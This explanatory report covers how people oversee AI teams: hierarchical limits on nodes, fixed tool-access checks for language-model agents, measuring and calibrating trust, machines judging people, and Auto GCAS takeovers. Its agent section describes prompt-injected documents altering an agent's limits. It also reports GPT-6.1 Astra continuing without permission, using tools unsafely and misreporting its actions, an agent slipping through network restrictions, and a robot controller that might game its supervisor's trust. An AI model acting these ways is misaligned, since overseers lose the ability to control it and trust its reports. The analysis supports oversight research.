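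When a node receives a new task, Gillespie's procedure runs as follows:

1. The node receives the task and the criteria for success from its superior.
2. It checks that the task lies within its authorised power.
3. It draws up possible plans, compares them with the current situation and the available resources, and predicts the results of N options.
4. Value judgement assesses the M options that qualify, where M is at most N, and ranks them.
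5. The behaviour generator compares the top option with the node's authorised power.
6. If the option passes, the node acts on it and records the new plan in the shared database. If the option fails, the behaviour generator tries another.
7. If no option passes, the node switches to a fail-safe plan and informs its superior.

The superior then goes through the same steps with a wider view and more authority. It may give the node different instructions, or temporarily change the node's limits if its own predictions allow this. If it finds no acceptable option either, it passes the problem up another level. Nodes on the same level also compare each new plan with their own and refer any conflict they cannot resolve.

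Gillespie allows machine learning in every part of the node except the behaviour generator. Learned software may recognise obstacles, predict delays, detect early signs of overload and even rank the options, although he says the next level up may need to confirm the ranking. A learned planner's proposal is one of the N options, competing with those from ordinary software and subject to the same fixed check. If the behaviour generator kept learning, the limits could change, and nobody could tell the team leader or a regulator what the node might do next. Gillespie also notes that AI "will always generate a solution", even when every solution is bad, so some part of the system must be able to reject them all.

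He makes one exception, allowing the behaviour generator to contain comparison tools that engineers developed with AI, if they test the tools thoroughly and the tools cannot change after installation. This exception could be a large one, because a frozen neural network can still behave in ways its designers did not expect. Comparing two numbers does not require a neural network, so such tools would mainly be useful for vaguer limits, where a wrong answer would also be hardest to spot.

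### An invented example: the late delivery

In the invented firm, a van carrying a hospital's order breaks down. The task manager for that delivery may reroute other vans but may not delay any other delivery by more than 30 minutes.

A learned planner produces two options. The first diverts a nearby van that is on its way to a bakery, which would save the hospital 50 minutes and delay the bakery by 45. The second uses a van from a quieter route, which would save the hospital 20 minutes and delay another customer by 10. Value judgement ranks the first option higher because it saves more time, but the behaviour generator rejects it because the bakery's delay exceeds the 30-minute limit. The second option is within the limit, so the task manager sends that van its new route.

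If the second option had failed too, the node would have left the other vans on their routes and referred the problem to Level 3. Level 3 might have information about a spare van, or the authority to allow a 45-minute delay in this one case. If it had neither, the duty manager would get the question, with the options and their predicted delays.

The example also shows a drawback of the procedure. The hospital waits 30 minutes longer than necessary for the sake of some bread, and the duty manager would probably have chosen the first option. But the node refers the decision to her only when no option passes, so she never learns that a better one existed. A designer could add a rule that the node must also refer the decision when a forbidden option is much better than the best permitted one. Gillespie's triggers for defined types of critical action might catch some of these cases, if someone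 anticipated them.

### The care robot

Gillespie's example is the care robot from the previous section, whose elderly user refuses a medicine. A health-care provider leases out and maintains the robot, and the user is the team leader. Level 2 issues the instruction to offer the medicine again. After several refusals, the robot alerts a medical professional, which Gillespie treats as the fail-safe mode.

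The elderly person is both the team leader and the robot's patient. Referral should end with the team leader, but here the team leader is the one refusing the medicine, so the robot has to refer the refusal to someone outside the team. Gillespie generally lets a team leader change the authorised power of particular nodes, and someone would have to decide whether a patient may use this to switch off the alerts.

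The limit is also much harder to write than the delivery firm's. Whether to call for help depends on which medicine the person has missed, because missing insulin several times may be harmful, while missing a vitamin tablet several times is not. It also depends on how far the person's condition differs from what the robot's model predicts, and on how confidential the information is. Gillespie points out that software that calls the emergency services must meet at least the standards for safety-related systems, and may have to meet those for safety-critical systems. He considers the safety-critical standard very high for a constantly changing model of one individual.

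### Problems with the design

Gillespie analyses the design but reports no trial of it. He applies the architecture on paper to the pilot, the care robot and a planetary rover, partly to find out what still needs research. Engineers have used 4D/RCS in experimental vehicles that drive over rough ground, but this does not show that authorised power prevents harm or keeps a team leader properly informed. The objections below are also arguments about the design, and a trial might resolve some of them.

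Gillespie holds whoever writes the limits responsible for much of the safety, and he thinks writing them is manageable for one function within one node. This seems right for the delivery firm. He also thinks that the limits of all the nodes together limit the behaviour of the whole system, but that does not help much with harms that add up. Three task managers could each delay the bakery by 25 minutes, within their limit of 30, and the bread would be 75 minutes late. The nodes share a database and could detect the problem, but only if somebody has specified that the total delay matters.

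Someone then has to turn "reasonable" into a number. Gillespie thinks this is feasible at the lower levels, where engineers can set technical bounds that prevent physical harm. At the higher levels, he expects lawyers, social scientists and engineers to work through repeated revisions until the softer terms become fixed limits. Engineers already have a principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Self Driving Cars 360's *How to engineer self driving cars with risk and responsibility in mind*, this gives manufacturers clarity, because some risks may remain but good design should provide a defence against litigation. But the principle still depends on the word "reasonably" and does not supply the number. A 30-minute delay is fine for books but could be serious for blood, so the firm would soon need different limits for different goods, and each exception would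 add another chance of error.

A more basic problem is that the behaviour generator compares the limit with a prediction. The 10-minute delay in the example is only the world model's estimate. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the real delay would exceed 30 minutes about 9% of the time. An option with a predicted delay of 28 minutes would also pass the check, but it would break the limit about 45% of the time. Ranking the options makes this worse, because an option is more likely to rank first if the model has overestimated its benefits.

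Gillespie suggests a node could run several simulations to represent its uncertainty. The designer might then require the delay to stay under 30 minutes in 95% of them. With errors of this size, the node could accept only options with a predicted delay of about 5 minutes or less. The second option would also fail, and the task manager would have to refer the problem.

Some errors would also affect many nodes at once, because all the nodes on a level share a database. Gillespie wants changes to the world models to be strictly controlled and authorised by the next level up, and he wants the models at different levels to be consistent. Consistency checks can find disagreements between models but not a mistake that they all contain. The ban on learning in the behaviour generator therefore protects the limit, but the generator could still compare a wrong number with it.

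False referrals are the next difficulty. Gillespie writes that the rate of false alarms must be low if people are to keep trusting the system. Suppose the delivery firm's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and the duty manager needs to see two of them. If the system refers both and only 1% of the others, she gets about twelve referrals, ten of them unnecessary, and may well start to approve them without reading. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems for AI agents, that users of ordinary software often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. Gillespie's approach allows a team leader who does not trust a node to tighten its authorised power so that more of its actions come to her, but a leader with too many referrals will be tempted to loosen it.

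Gillespie's account of when to refer is also hard to reconcile with his rule about learning. He writes that this decision will require "intelligent AI analysis" of mostly uncertain data, but the behaviour generator, which is not supposed to learn, makes the final check. Perhaps learned software could estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and everything above a fixed threshold could be referred. That would comply with his rule about learning, but learned software would still greatly influence what the team leader sees.

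Finally, a strict hierarchy may be too slow for a team that keeps reallocating its tasks. Two task managers might swap vans within a second, but under Gillespie's rule the level above has to authorise the transfer. He lets the designer decide whether Level 4 nodes may negotiate swaps among themselves. Such negotiation would save Level 3 some work but might leave its world model out of date. In NIST's battalion, a vehicle makes a new plan every 5 seconds, a group of vehicles about every minute and a platoon about every 5 minutes. If each level waited for its next round of planning, a question from a vehicle to its platoon could take six minutes. The real delay should often be shorter, because every level also has faster loops that react to events.

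Albus and colleagues designed 4D/RCS so that its hierarchy can change during operation. A group of unmanned aircraft, for example, can pass from the controller at its base to one for the route and then to one for combat. Each vehicle also carries a "surrogate chain of command", a set of copies of its superiors' nodes. If the vehicle loses contact, these nodes estimate what its superiors would order. This is a sensible way to keep a vehicle working when the radio fails, but it makes responsibility harder to trace, because the commander did not actually give the order that the software estimated she would have given. Because the hierarchy can change, an inquiry would also need a record of which node was superior to which at each moment.

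Gillespie's planetary rover raises a simple version of the same problem, because it has one possible leader on Earth and another among the visiting astronauts. He assumes a protocol will stop Earth from sending instructions while the rover has a local leader. Such a protocol would be much harder to write if many people and machines were changing places every few minutes.

Gillespie accepts that using little or no AI could avoid many of the difficulties. The system would then be less flexible, and he concedes that one could call it an adaptive control system rather than a team.

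### Agents built on language models

Many newer AI systems lack the separate parts that this design needs. For example, a software agent built on a language model can use tools such as email, a web browser or a company's databases. The same model reads the task, makes a plan, chooses an option and issues the command that sends the email. Because the model does the work of the world model, value judgement and the behaviour generator, the system has no non-learning part in which to put the limits.

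Developers can write the limits into the model's instructions, but then the model has to interpret the limits as well as the task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach a brittle last guardrail. One reason is that a document the model reads may contain a hidden instruction, which can change how the model applies its limits.

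Their solution is close to Gillespie's. They put a fixed check between the agent and its tools, where the agent cannot change it. Every request is denied by default. The owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow this. The check can then permit, deny or defer a request. A deferred request waits for an outside decision and is denied if none arrives. Even when the check permits a request, it can reduce the number of records or remove secret fields before the model receives the reply.

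The scheme of Millstone and colleagues is stricter than Gillespie's design in one respect, because nobody can use an agent's policy to go beyond what the owner has allowed. Gillespie lets a higher node, which may be a machine with learned predictions, temporarily change the limits of a lower one.

The researchers tested the check with four language models on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and handle IT requests. Some tasks included an attacker who adapted to the agent's responses. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. When they gave each cluster of trials equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from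 27.7 to 54.9.

The agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. Some of the lost tasks were probably ones they had completed only by breaking a rule, since the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 points.

These results are impressive, but they come from the system's developers. Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda, which runs its own version of the system, and they used simulated databases. Their evaluation left out lasting human approval and limits on totals and sequences of actions. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed check can block forbidden requests, but it provides little evidence about referral to a person, the step that matters most for critical decisions. The check also failed to stop every leak, as four final answers contained an exact protected value that the models had worked out without ever receiving it.

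The check is also narrower than Gillespie's because it has no world model. It can adjust to circumstances, for instance by holding back a software update after office hours, but it does not predict what will happen next. If an agent is allowed to email a customer, the check may let through an email that makes a promise the company cannot keep.

A person still has to choose the right limits. Michael and Roesner describe a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share their passport. They reviewed 21 systems that let each user have their own limits. None fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that gives the same result every time, though twelve had such enforcement. Five predicted the user's limits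 from the context, so learned software both wrote the rules and worked under them, which Gillespie's design would hardly allow.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from two companies in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to ask for permission very often or to let an AI reviewer decide, with little transparency. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set limits for the browser. The companies may have changed their products since then, but Gillespie's team leader faces the same choice between too many questions and too little control.

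Another approach is to restrict the model itself. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes language models that can run with only part of their computations available, so that a particular user gets a model with fewer abilities. This could help where an ability is dangerous no matter who uses it. It seems less useful for the delivery firm, because rerouting a van takes the same abilities whether the delay is 10 minutes or 45.

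A recent case shows what can happen when a model decides for itself whether to refer an action. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. These press accounts don't include failure rates. Both faults would undermine Gillespie's design, in which each node must refer what it may not do and report truthfully to its superior. An external check would help with both, because it can stop a request that the model should have referred, and its log does not depend on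 the model's own account.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it persist through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In Gillespie's design, a persistent planner should do little harm, because it only produces more options for the behaviour generator to check. But an agent with many tools may find a route that the check does not cover. In a separate incident that month, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. A persistent agent might also split a forbidden action into permitted ones. If the check rejected a 45-minute delay for the bakery, the agent could ask for 25 minutes and then another 20, and both requests would pass unless the limit applied to the total.

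## How people and machines judge whether to trust each other

A fixed limit can keep a machine from doing something forbidden, but the pilot still has to decide how much to rely on it within that limit. She overtrusts her software if she relies on it more than its performance justifies, and will then accept wrong labels; if she relies on it less, she undertrusts it and wastes time on work that the software does better. Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes, but it has to match the software's performance at the task at hand, because a level of trust that is right on average can be badly wrong in particular conditions.

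### Right on average, wrong in fog

Suppose the software labels 95% of vehicles correctly in clear weather but only 70% in fog, while the pilot gets 85% right in both. If four out of five labels are made in clear weather, the software is right 90% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only this overall figure will conclude that the software is better than she is and always defer to it. In fog, she will be right 70% of the time instead of 85%.

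| What the pilot does | Correct in clear weather | Correct in fog | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always defers to the software | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Defers only in clear weather | 95% | 85% | 93% |

Over 1,000 labels, a pilot who always defers to the software makes 30 more mistakes than one who defers only in clear weather, and all 30 happen in fog. Undertrust adds more mistakes in this example. If a pilot sees the software fail on a foggy first mission and ignores it from then on, she makes 80 more mistakes than the pilot who defers only in clear weather. A training course that only warned pilots against overtrust could therefore make the team less accurate.

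To switch with the weather, she has to judge separately how well the software works in fog. That takes experience, and only one label in five comes in fog. She may also never learn whether a particular label was right, especially if she turned away from the target.

A person can trust a machine because its reasoning seems sound or because its results have been good. Jacovi and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic trust. A pilot who knows that the software depends on sharp outlines can expect trouble in fog before she has flown in any, whereas good results in sunshine alone would give her no reason to expect it. But results are easier to check than explanations, because an explanation can be plausible without describing what the software does. The pilot will therefore mostly have to depend on the record of its results, which should give separate figures for fog.

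Better calibration does not always improve results. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, cites conflicting findings and says that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. One explanation it quotes is that calibration does not matter when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases. If fog misled the pilot on the same images as the software, she would gain nothing by switching to her own judgement.

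The committee also cites the point that people may sensibly rely on a machine that performs worse than they do if this frees them for something more important. The pilot might accept a less accurate label for a parked lorry while she watches for missiles, but she is unlikely to accept one for a vehicle she is about to strike. She may also distrust the software when it is right, for example if it uses a radar reading she cannot see and its label conflicts with the limited information she has.

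### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Established questionnaires have a dozen or more items, so researchers usually give them before or after a task and miss changes in trust during it. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss and colleagues (2025) instead paused their experiment every 45 seconds and asked people to rate a single statement, "I trust this autonomous system", on a slider. These ratings agreed fairly well with a standard 12-item survey, with an adjusted R² of 0.72. However, a pilot on a real mission could not stop that often to give ratings.

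Researchers can also observe people's behaviour without interrupting them, such as how often they check or overrule the machine's answers. But this measures reliance, and people can rely on a machine for reasons other than trust. An overloaded pilot may accept a label she doubts because she has no time to check it. The National Academies' committee criticises the many studies that equate trust with reliance or compliance. It also thinks researchers should measure distrust separately, since some evidence suggests that distrust is more than low trust. When highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, which an average would hide.

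Physiological signals such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity can be measured continuously, but they respond to many things besides trust. A pilot's heart may race because she doubts the software or because she is under fire. In their chapter of the critical-loop book, *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024) consider such measurements unrealistic for real teamwork.

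None of these methods measures calibration by itself. A pilot who sets the slider to 80% does not necessarily expect the software to be right 80% of the time. To check whether her trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know when the software was right, and count how often she accepted wrong labels and rejected correct ones.

### Predicting how trust changes

If a machine could estimate its supervisor's trust during a task, it could respond before she relied on it too much or too little. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a simple model for this purpose. In its basic form, it calculates trust at the next moment from trust now and the machine's recent performance:

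T(k+1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G

Here T is trust, P is performance and k counts the time steps. A sets how much of the present trust carries over, B sets the effect of performance, and G raises or lowers trust by a constant amount. Many people lose trust faster than they gain it. Earlier linear models did not reflect this, because they used the same A, B and G for good and bad performance. Williams and colleagues therefore use a "switched" linear model, with one set of values when performance is below a baseline and another when it is at or above it. Further rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

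To fit the model, the researchers recruited 51 people to supervise simulated robots searching a 50 km by 50 km region for 30 survivors. The supervisors could only change how far the robots spread out. A wide formation covered the ground faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. The supervisors also did subtraction problems and adjusted their reported trust five percentage points at a time. The simulation paused if someone made no report for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested its predictions on the second.

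The researchers found three groups of people. The largest, the "ambivalent" group (59.2%), carried trust over in much the same way after good and bad performance. The "pessimistic" group (32.6%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, while the "optimistic" group (8.2%) lost it slowly and regained it quickly. These percentages match groups of 29, 16 and 4, a total of 49 people rather than 51.

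The result supports the idea that one model of trust will not suit everybody, but the evidence for these particular groups is weaker, because four people are very few for a group. In the fitted equations for the pessimists, B is negative, so better performance directly lowers trust at the next step. It seems unlikely that a third of people respond this way. More likely, the performance measure, which depends on how quickly the robots had recently found survivors, did not capture what these supervisors cared about.

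Williams and colleagues also report that the group models had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everyone, and that for two of the groups they did better than models of each individual. They think the individual models fitted the quirks of the first session too closely. This is plausible, but the comparison with the single model may favour the groups. Each group's figure appears to cover only its own members, and the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among everyone, even if the models are equally good.

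Rindfuss and colleagues took many more measurements from far fewer people. Twelve participants looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data using a system that classified the images. They could accept its classification or review the data themselves. Each participant worked with four versions of the system on four different days. Two versions were right 84% of the time and two were right 67% of the time. In each pair, one version used natural language and the other was terse and robotic. The participants did not know these settings. Every session had six trials with eight slider ratings each, which gave 2,304 ratings.

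Meanwhile, sensors recorded the participants' heartbeat, breathing, sweating, eye movements, and the electrical activity and oxygen levels in their brains. The researchers added mouse clicks, personality scores and personal details such as age. An automatic procedure kept, on average, about 320 of the 680 possible predictors. The team fitted the model to five trials from each session and used it to predict the ratings in the sixth. Its Q² was 0.64, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is roughly the result of always guessing the average. Its typical error was 13% of the rating scale.

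This is a good result for people whose data the model was trained on. The predictions got worse when the researchers left all of one person's data out of the training, and they were also worse for participants whose trust changed sharply. Some people gave steadily high ratings and others steadily low ones, so a model can score well partly by telling the twelve participants apart, which personality scores and age would help it do. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a machine could learn to predict a familiar operator's trust than a new operator's. Even the familiar operator would have to wear a sensor cap.

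Williams and colleagues plan to feed their estimate into the robots' controller so that it can guide the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. That could be useful, but a controller that aims at a level of trust may reach that level even when the robots' performance doesn't justify it. For example, the robots might collect the easiest survivors first because a fast start impresses the supervisor. A safer target would be for her to intervene when she should.

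### Restoring calibration

When a pilot's trust is wrong, someone has to correct it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, reviewed ways a machine can affect its user's trust. He called them "assurances", a word engineers use more narrowly to mean evidence of safety. One of his examples is an unmanned vehicle that reports how likely its plan is to succeed. Israelsen stressed that an assurance may lower trust as well as raise it. In fog, the pilot's software should lower trust, for instance by marking its labels as unreliable.

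Such a warning may still fail if the pilot is too busy to read it or has seen so many that she ignores them. One chapter of the critical-loop book proposes using causal models to separate the effects of these factors. It introduces structural equation models, which describe the links between causes and effects with equations, and Bayesian networks, which describe them with probabilities. It then builds a Bayesian network for an example scenario in which a team navigates and identifies threats with the help of an autonomous system.

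In a small invented network, arrows run from "warning" and "workload" to "the pilot checks the label". When her workload is low, the warning raises the chance that she checks from 40% to 90%. When it is high, the warning raises the chance only from 20% to 30%. If her workload is low 60% of the time, the warning raises the overall chance from 32% to 66%. Always keeping her workload low as well would raise it to 90%. A designer who looked only at the warning might work on its wording and miss the need to reduce the pilot's tasks.

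The arrows matter because they represent causes. If careful pilots switch warnings on more often, a simple comparison would make the warnings look more effective than they are. A causal model separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of the pilots' carefulness. But it only works out the consequences of the arrows and probabilities it is given. The chapter's network represents a model scenario, so it can help researchers choose what to test, but it is not evidence that any intervention restores calibration in a real team.

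The National Academies' committee thinks designers have focused too much on making machines transparent. It recommends more research on "directability", each team member's ability to influence what the other does. A pilot who can tell the software to stop labeling small vehicles in fog has less need to know exactly how much to trust those labels.

### When the machine judges the person

People in a team also need to be reliable, and a machine that shares work with them may have to predict what they will do. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the example of a car with two modes. Normally a person drives and follows the car's instructions, but the car takes over if it recognises danger. To know when to take over, the car needs an estimate, called artificial trust, of how well the person will drive.

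The chapter borrows the terms *krypta* for a person's hidden qualities, such as skill or honesty, and *manifesta* for the observable signs of them. A car, for example, cannot observe a driver's skill, but it can record how smoothly the driver brakes.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues' first guess is that the qualities that matter are the three in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people. Ability is whether the driver has the necessary skills, benevolence is whether the driver wishes the other party well, and integrity is whether the driver keeps to principles the other party accepts. It is fairly clear how a car could estimate ability, but much less clear what driving behaviour would show benevolence towards a car.

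The chapter argues that no single list of qualities will suit every team. On an assembly line, ability may be nearly all that matters. In a search of collapsed buildings, someone may have to choose which victim to help first, so integrity matters too. How long a team lasts also matters. Rescuers who met an hour ago have no shared history, so they depend on *swift trust*, a quick first judgement based on things like reputation and surface cues, which they adjust as they work. Other relevant factors include how urgent the task is, whether the team members are in the same place, who is senior, and what each of them knows. Centeio Jorge and colleagues present most of these effects as hypotheses to test in experiments.

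They then write trust as a belief about trustworthiness. In slightly simplified notation:

T(x, y, τ, E) = the belief of x about TW(y, x, τ, E)

T is the trust of x in y, TW is the actual trustworthiness of y towards x, τ is the task and E is the make-up of the team. Trust is appropriate when the belief equals the actual value. For the car's trust in the driver, the chapter suggests a weighted sum:

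trust = w₁ × ability + w₂ × benevolence + w₃ × integrity

The car estimates each quality, and the weights depend on the situation. The drawback of a sum is that a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a perfectly honest and well-meaning passenger who has never learned to drive would score two thirds. Centeio Jorge and colleagues accept that more complex structures may be appropriate. Requiring a minimum level of each quality would be an easy improvement.

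The formulas also cover the driver's trust in the car, which the car could try to correct. The chapter counts it as overtrust if the driver rates the car more highly than the car rates itself, and as undertrust if the driver rates it lower. (The last two formulas apply these labels to the car's trust in the driver, but by the chapter's definitions they should concern the driver's trust in the car.) The method depends on how accurately the machine rates itself. Suppose the pilot's software wrongly puts its accuracy in fog at 95%, and the pilot correctly puts it at 70%. By this rule she undertrusts the software, and it would try to increase her trust. The chapter does require the machine's self-rating to be accurate, but that is hardest to achieve in unfamiliar conditions, where the pilot most needs protection.

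### Estimating a person's ability

Ability is the easiest quality to quantify. Suppose a car has no information about a new driver, so it starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The car then observes 20 lane changes, 18 of which go well. The standard rule adds the 18 successes to the first number and the 2 failures to the second, giving Beta(19,3), which has an average of 19/22, or about 0.86. This estimate is still rough after only 20 observations, with a 95% range of about 0.70 to 0.97.

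The calculation assumes that the next lane change will be like the others. If the first 20 took place on a dry motorway by day, they may be weak evidence of how the same driver will perform on ice. The car could start again from Beta(1,1), but that would treat an experienced driver as a complete unknown. It could instead count each earlier lane change as a tenth of an observation, which would give an estimate of 2.8/4, or 0.70. The mathematics doesn't determine this fraction, so someone has to decide how similar the two tasks are, or collect data on drivers who have done both.

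If the car takes over whenever its estimate predicts that the driver will fail, it cannot observe whether the driver would have managed. A few early mistakes could then produce a low estimate that the driver has no chance to correct.

As of 2024, according to the chapter, nobody had successfully tested any of the proposed methods for computing hidden qualities from observable signs in interaction with people. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) refers to an earlier experiment in which people became less willing to collaborate after the machine malfunctioned. In such a case, a machine might record a person as unreliable when its own fault had caused the problem.

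The same paper proposes a new study in which a person and a software agent called RescueBot look for victims in a simulated disaster. In one version, the agent divides the work without regard to the person's preferences. In another, it estimates which tasks the person likes and takes the least popular ones itself. In a third, it also explains the division before the first mission. After that mission, all participants may change the plan for the next one. The paper gives the design but no results. It acknowledges that there is no "ground truth", since nobody knows a person's real trustworthiness, and proposes judging the method by whether the team works better and the person is more satisfied. This is a reasonable test for sharing out tasks, but it would be weak evidence for letting a machine take control, because a team can do better on average while the machine misjudges some of its members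 badly.

### When a machine may act on its distrust

A machine should not take over from a person just because it estimates their ability to be low. If the driver has a 0.86 chance of handling a situation and the car has 0.80, the car should leave the driver alone. Even if the car is slightly better, a sudden change of control adds risk. The car can also give a warning or offer help instead. Centeio Jorge and colleagues write in the RescueBot paper that designers have to choose a threshold based on whether they want the least risk, the best performance or the most satisfied person.

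Whether a machine should take over from a person depends on the stakes as well as the chance of failure. Let p be the probability that the person will fail, L the harm if that happens, and c the harm from a needless takeover. If the takeover always works, it reduces expected harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, that is, when p is greater than c/(L + c). If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold is about 0.1%. A car that followed this rule would take over constantly. But the calculation assumes that the car must decide now. Usually it can wait, and most apparent dangers will pass as the driver brakes or turns, so the best time to take over may be the last moment when doing so would still prevent a crash.

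The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, already works this way in fighter aircraft. It prevents pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents caused 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn, loses her sense of which way is up, or concentrates so hard on a target that she forgets her altitude. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

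Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It does this at the last instant and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

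Its record is good, but published counts of the aircraft and pilots it has saved differ, and none is a current total. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots on a page that dates the most recent confirmed save to July 2020, and 11 aircraft and 12 pilots on an undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. According to the undated page, the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 accidents.

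It is hard to decide what counts as a save, partly because nobody can know for certain that the pilot would not have pulled up in time. The F-22's version of the system, which works differently, activated in three incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin counts only one of them, over Alaska in 2020, as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three, as The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also reports. Counts of saves also leave out needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot show how often either error occurs.

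The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can only act on the data it receives. On 6 January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had radioed that his mission computer was faulty and that he could not determine his height. Taiwan's air force pressed the United States for faster installation. But a former F-16 instructor, quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes data from the mission computer, so it could not have worked if that computer had failed.

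An incident a month earlier, which NOWnews also describes, was the stronger case for installing Auto GCAS. Another Taiwanese pilot blacked out, and his F-16V fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a colleague's calls woke him. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

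Auto GCAS is probably the best example of a machine that rightly takes control from a person, and it acts only on where the aircraft is going. It works the same way for a brilliant pilot and a poor one, and does not try to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. This is possible because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, and because engineers can calculate the last moment for avoiding it. The system also hands control back within seconds. A decision to strike a vehicle has none of these features. Pilots may have good reasons for striking or holding back, and software cannot use a map to check whether their choice is right. The success of Auto GCAS therefore supports takeovers in a narrow set of emergencies, but gives little support to machines that act on a general estimate of a person's reliability.

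### Surveillance, misjudgement and authority

Artificial trust requires a machine to watch people closely. Rindfuss and colleagues suggest that operators could wear sensors at work so that a model could track their trust continuously. An employer might use the same data to decide whom to promote or dismiss, and operators who suspected this would have a reason to act calm and confident for the sensors, which would distort the measurements and make the job worse. A designer can reduce the problem by recording only task performance and deleting the records after each shift. But if a machine has acted on its estimate and somebody was hurt, an inquiry will need those records to meet Gillespie's requirement of traceability. A reasonable compromise would be to keep them for inquiries and bar managers from using them for anything else, although employees would need some way to check that managers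 complied.

The machine may also misjudge people. The risk seems greatest with swift trust, because it relies on surface cues, which can include accent or age, and the machine might treat a whole group of people as unreliable. Supporters can fairly reply that human supervisors make such mistakes too, and that a machine's estimate can at least be tested. That reply is much stronger for ability than for benevolence or integrity, which have no agreed value to test against. Restricting the estimate to ability at one specific task would help, as would letting people see and correct it, much as participants in the RescueBot study could change the division of work.

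Even an accurate machine could gradually take authority away from the team leader. If it assigns difficult cases to whichever team member it rates as most trustworthy, and that is usually itself, the leader will make fewer and fewer decisions even though nobody chose this. Centeio Jorge and colleagues want people to be able to intervene when they disagree with the machine's assessment, and note that a designer can reserve some decisions for humans. An override protects a pilot's authority only while she is awake and has time to use it. For other situations, someone has to decide beforehand when the machine may take over, which makes the takeover part of its authorised power. Whoever sets those conditions should be accountable for needless takeovers as well as for crashes the machine was not allowed to prevent.

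## Whether a person can notice a problem and act in time

An override protects people only if someone can use it before the harm occurs. Take the pilot who is on the loop and has ten seconds to press a stop button before her software releases the weapon. In those ten seconds she has to notice that the software has picked the wrong vehicle, understand what is wrong, decide to stop the release and press the button. Her supervision works only if:

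time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

Suppose a pilot has ten seconds to deal with a problem, and needs three to understand the picture, two to decide and one to press the button. She then has four seconds to notice the problem, so a five-second look at her fuel gauge makes her too late. A pilot who takes eight seconds on average will sometimes take twelve, so a good average isn't enough. A design that relies on a person needs figures for how quickly people respond and how often they fail to, just as a design that relies on a pump needs figures for how much water it can move and how often it fails.

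*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention. Intervention requires the opportunity, the ability and the resources to stop or change what the system is doing, so someone can watch a machine closely without being able to control it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings described people who could oversee self-driving cars but not intervene to prevent a crash.

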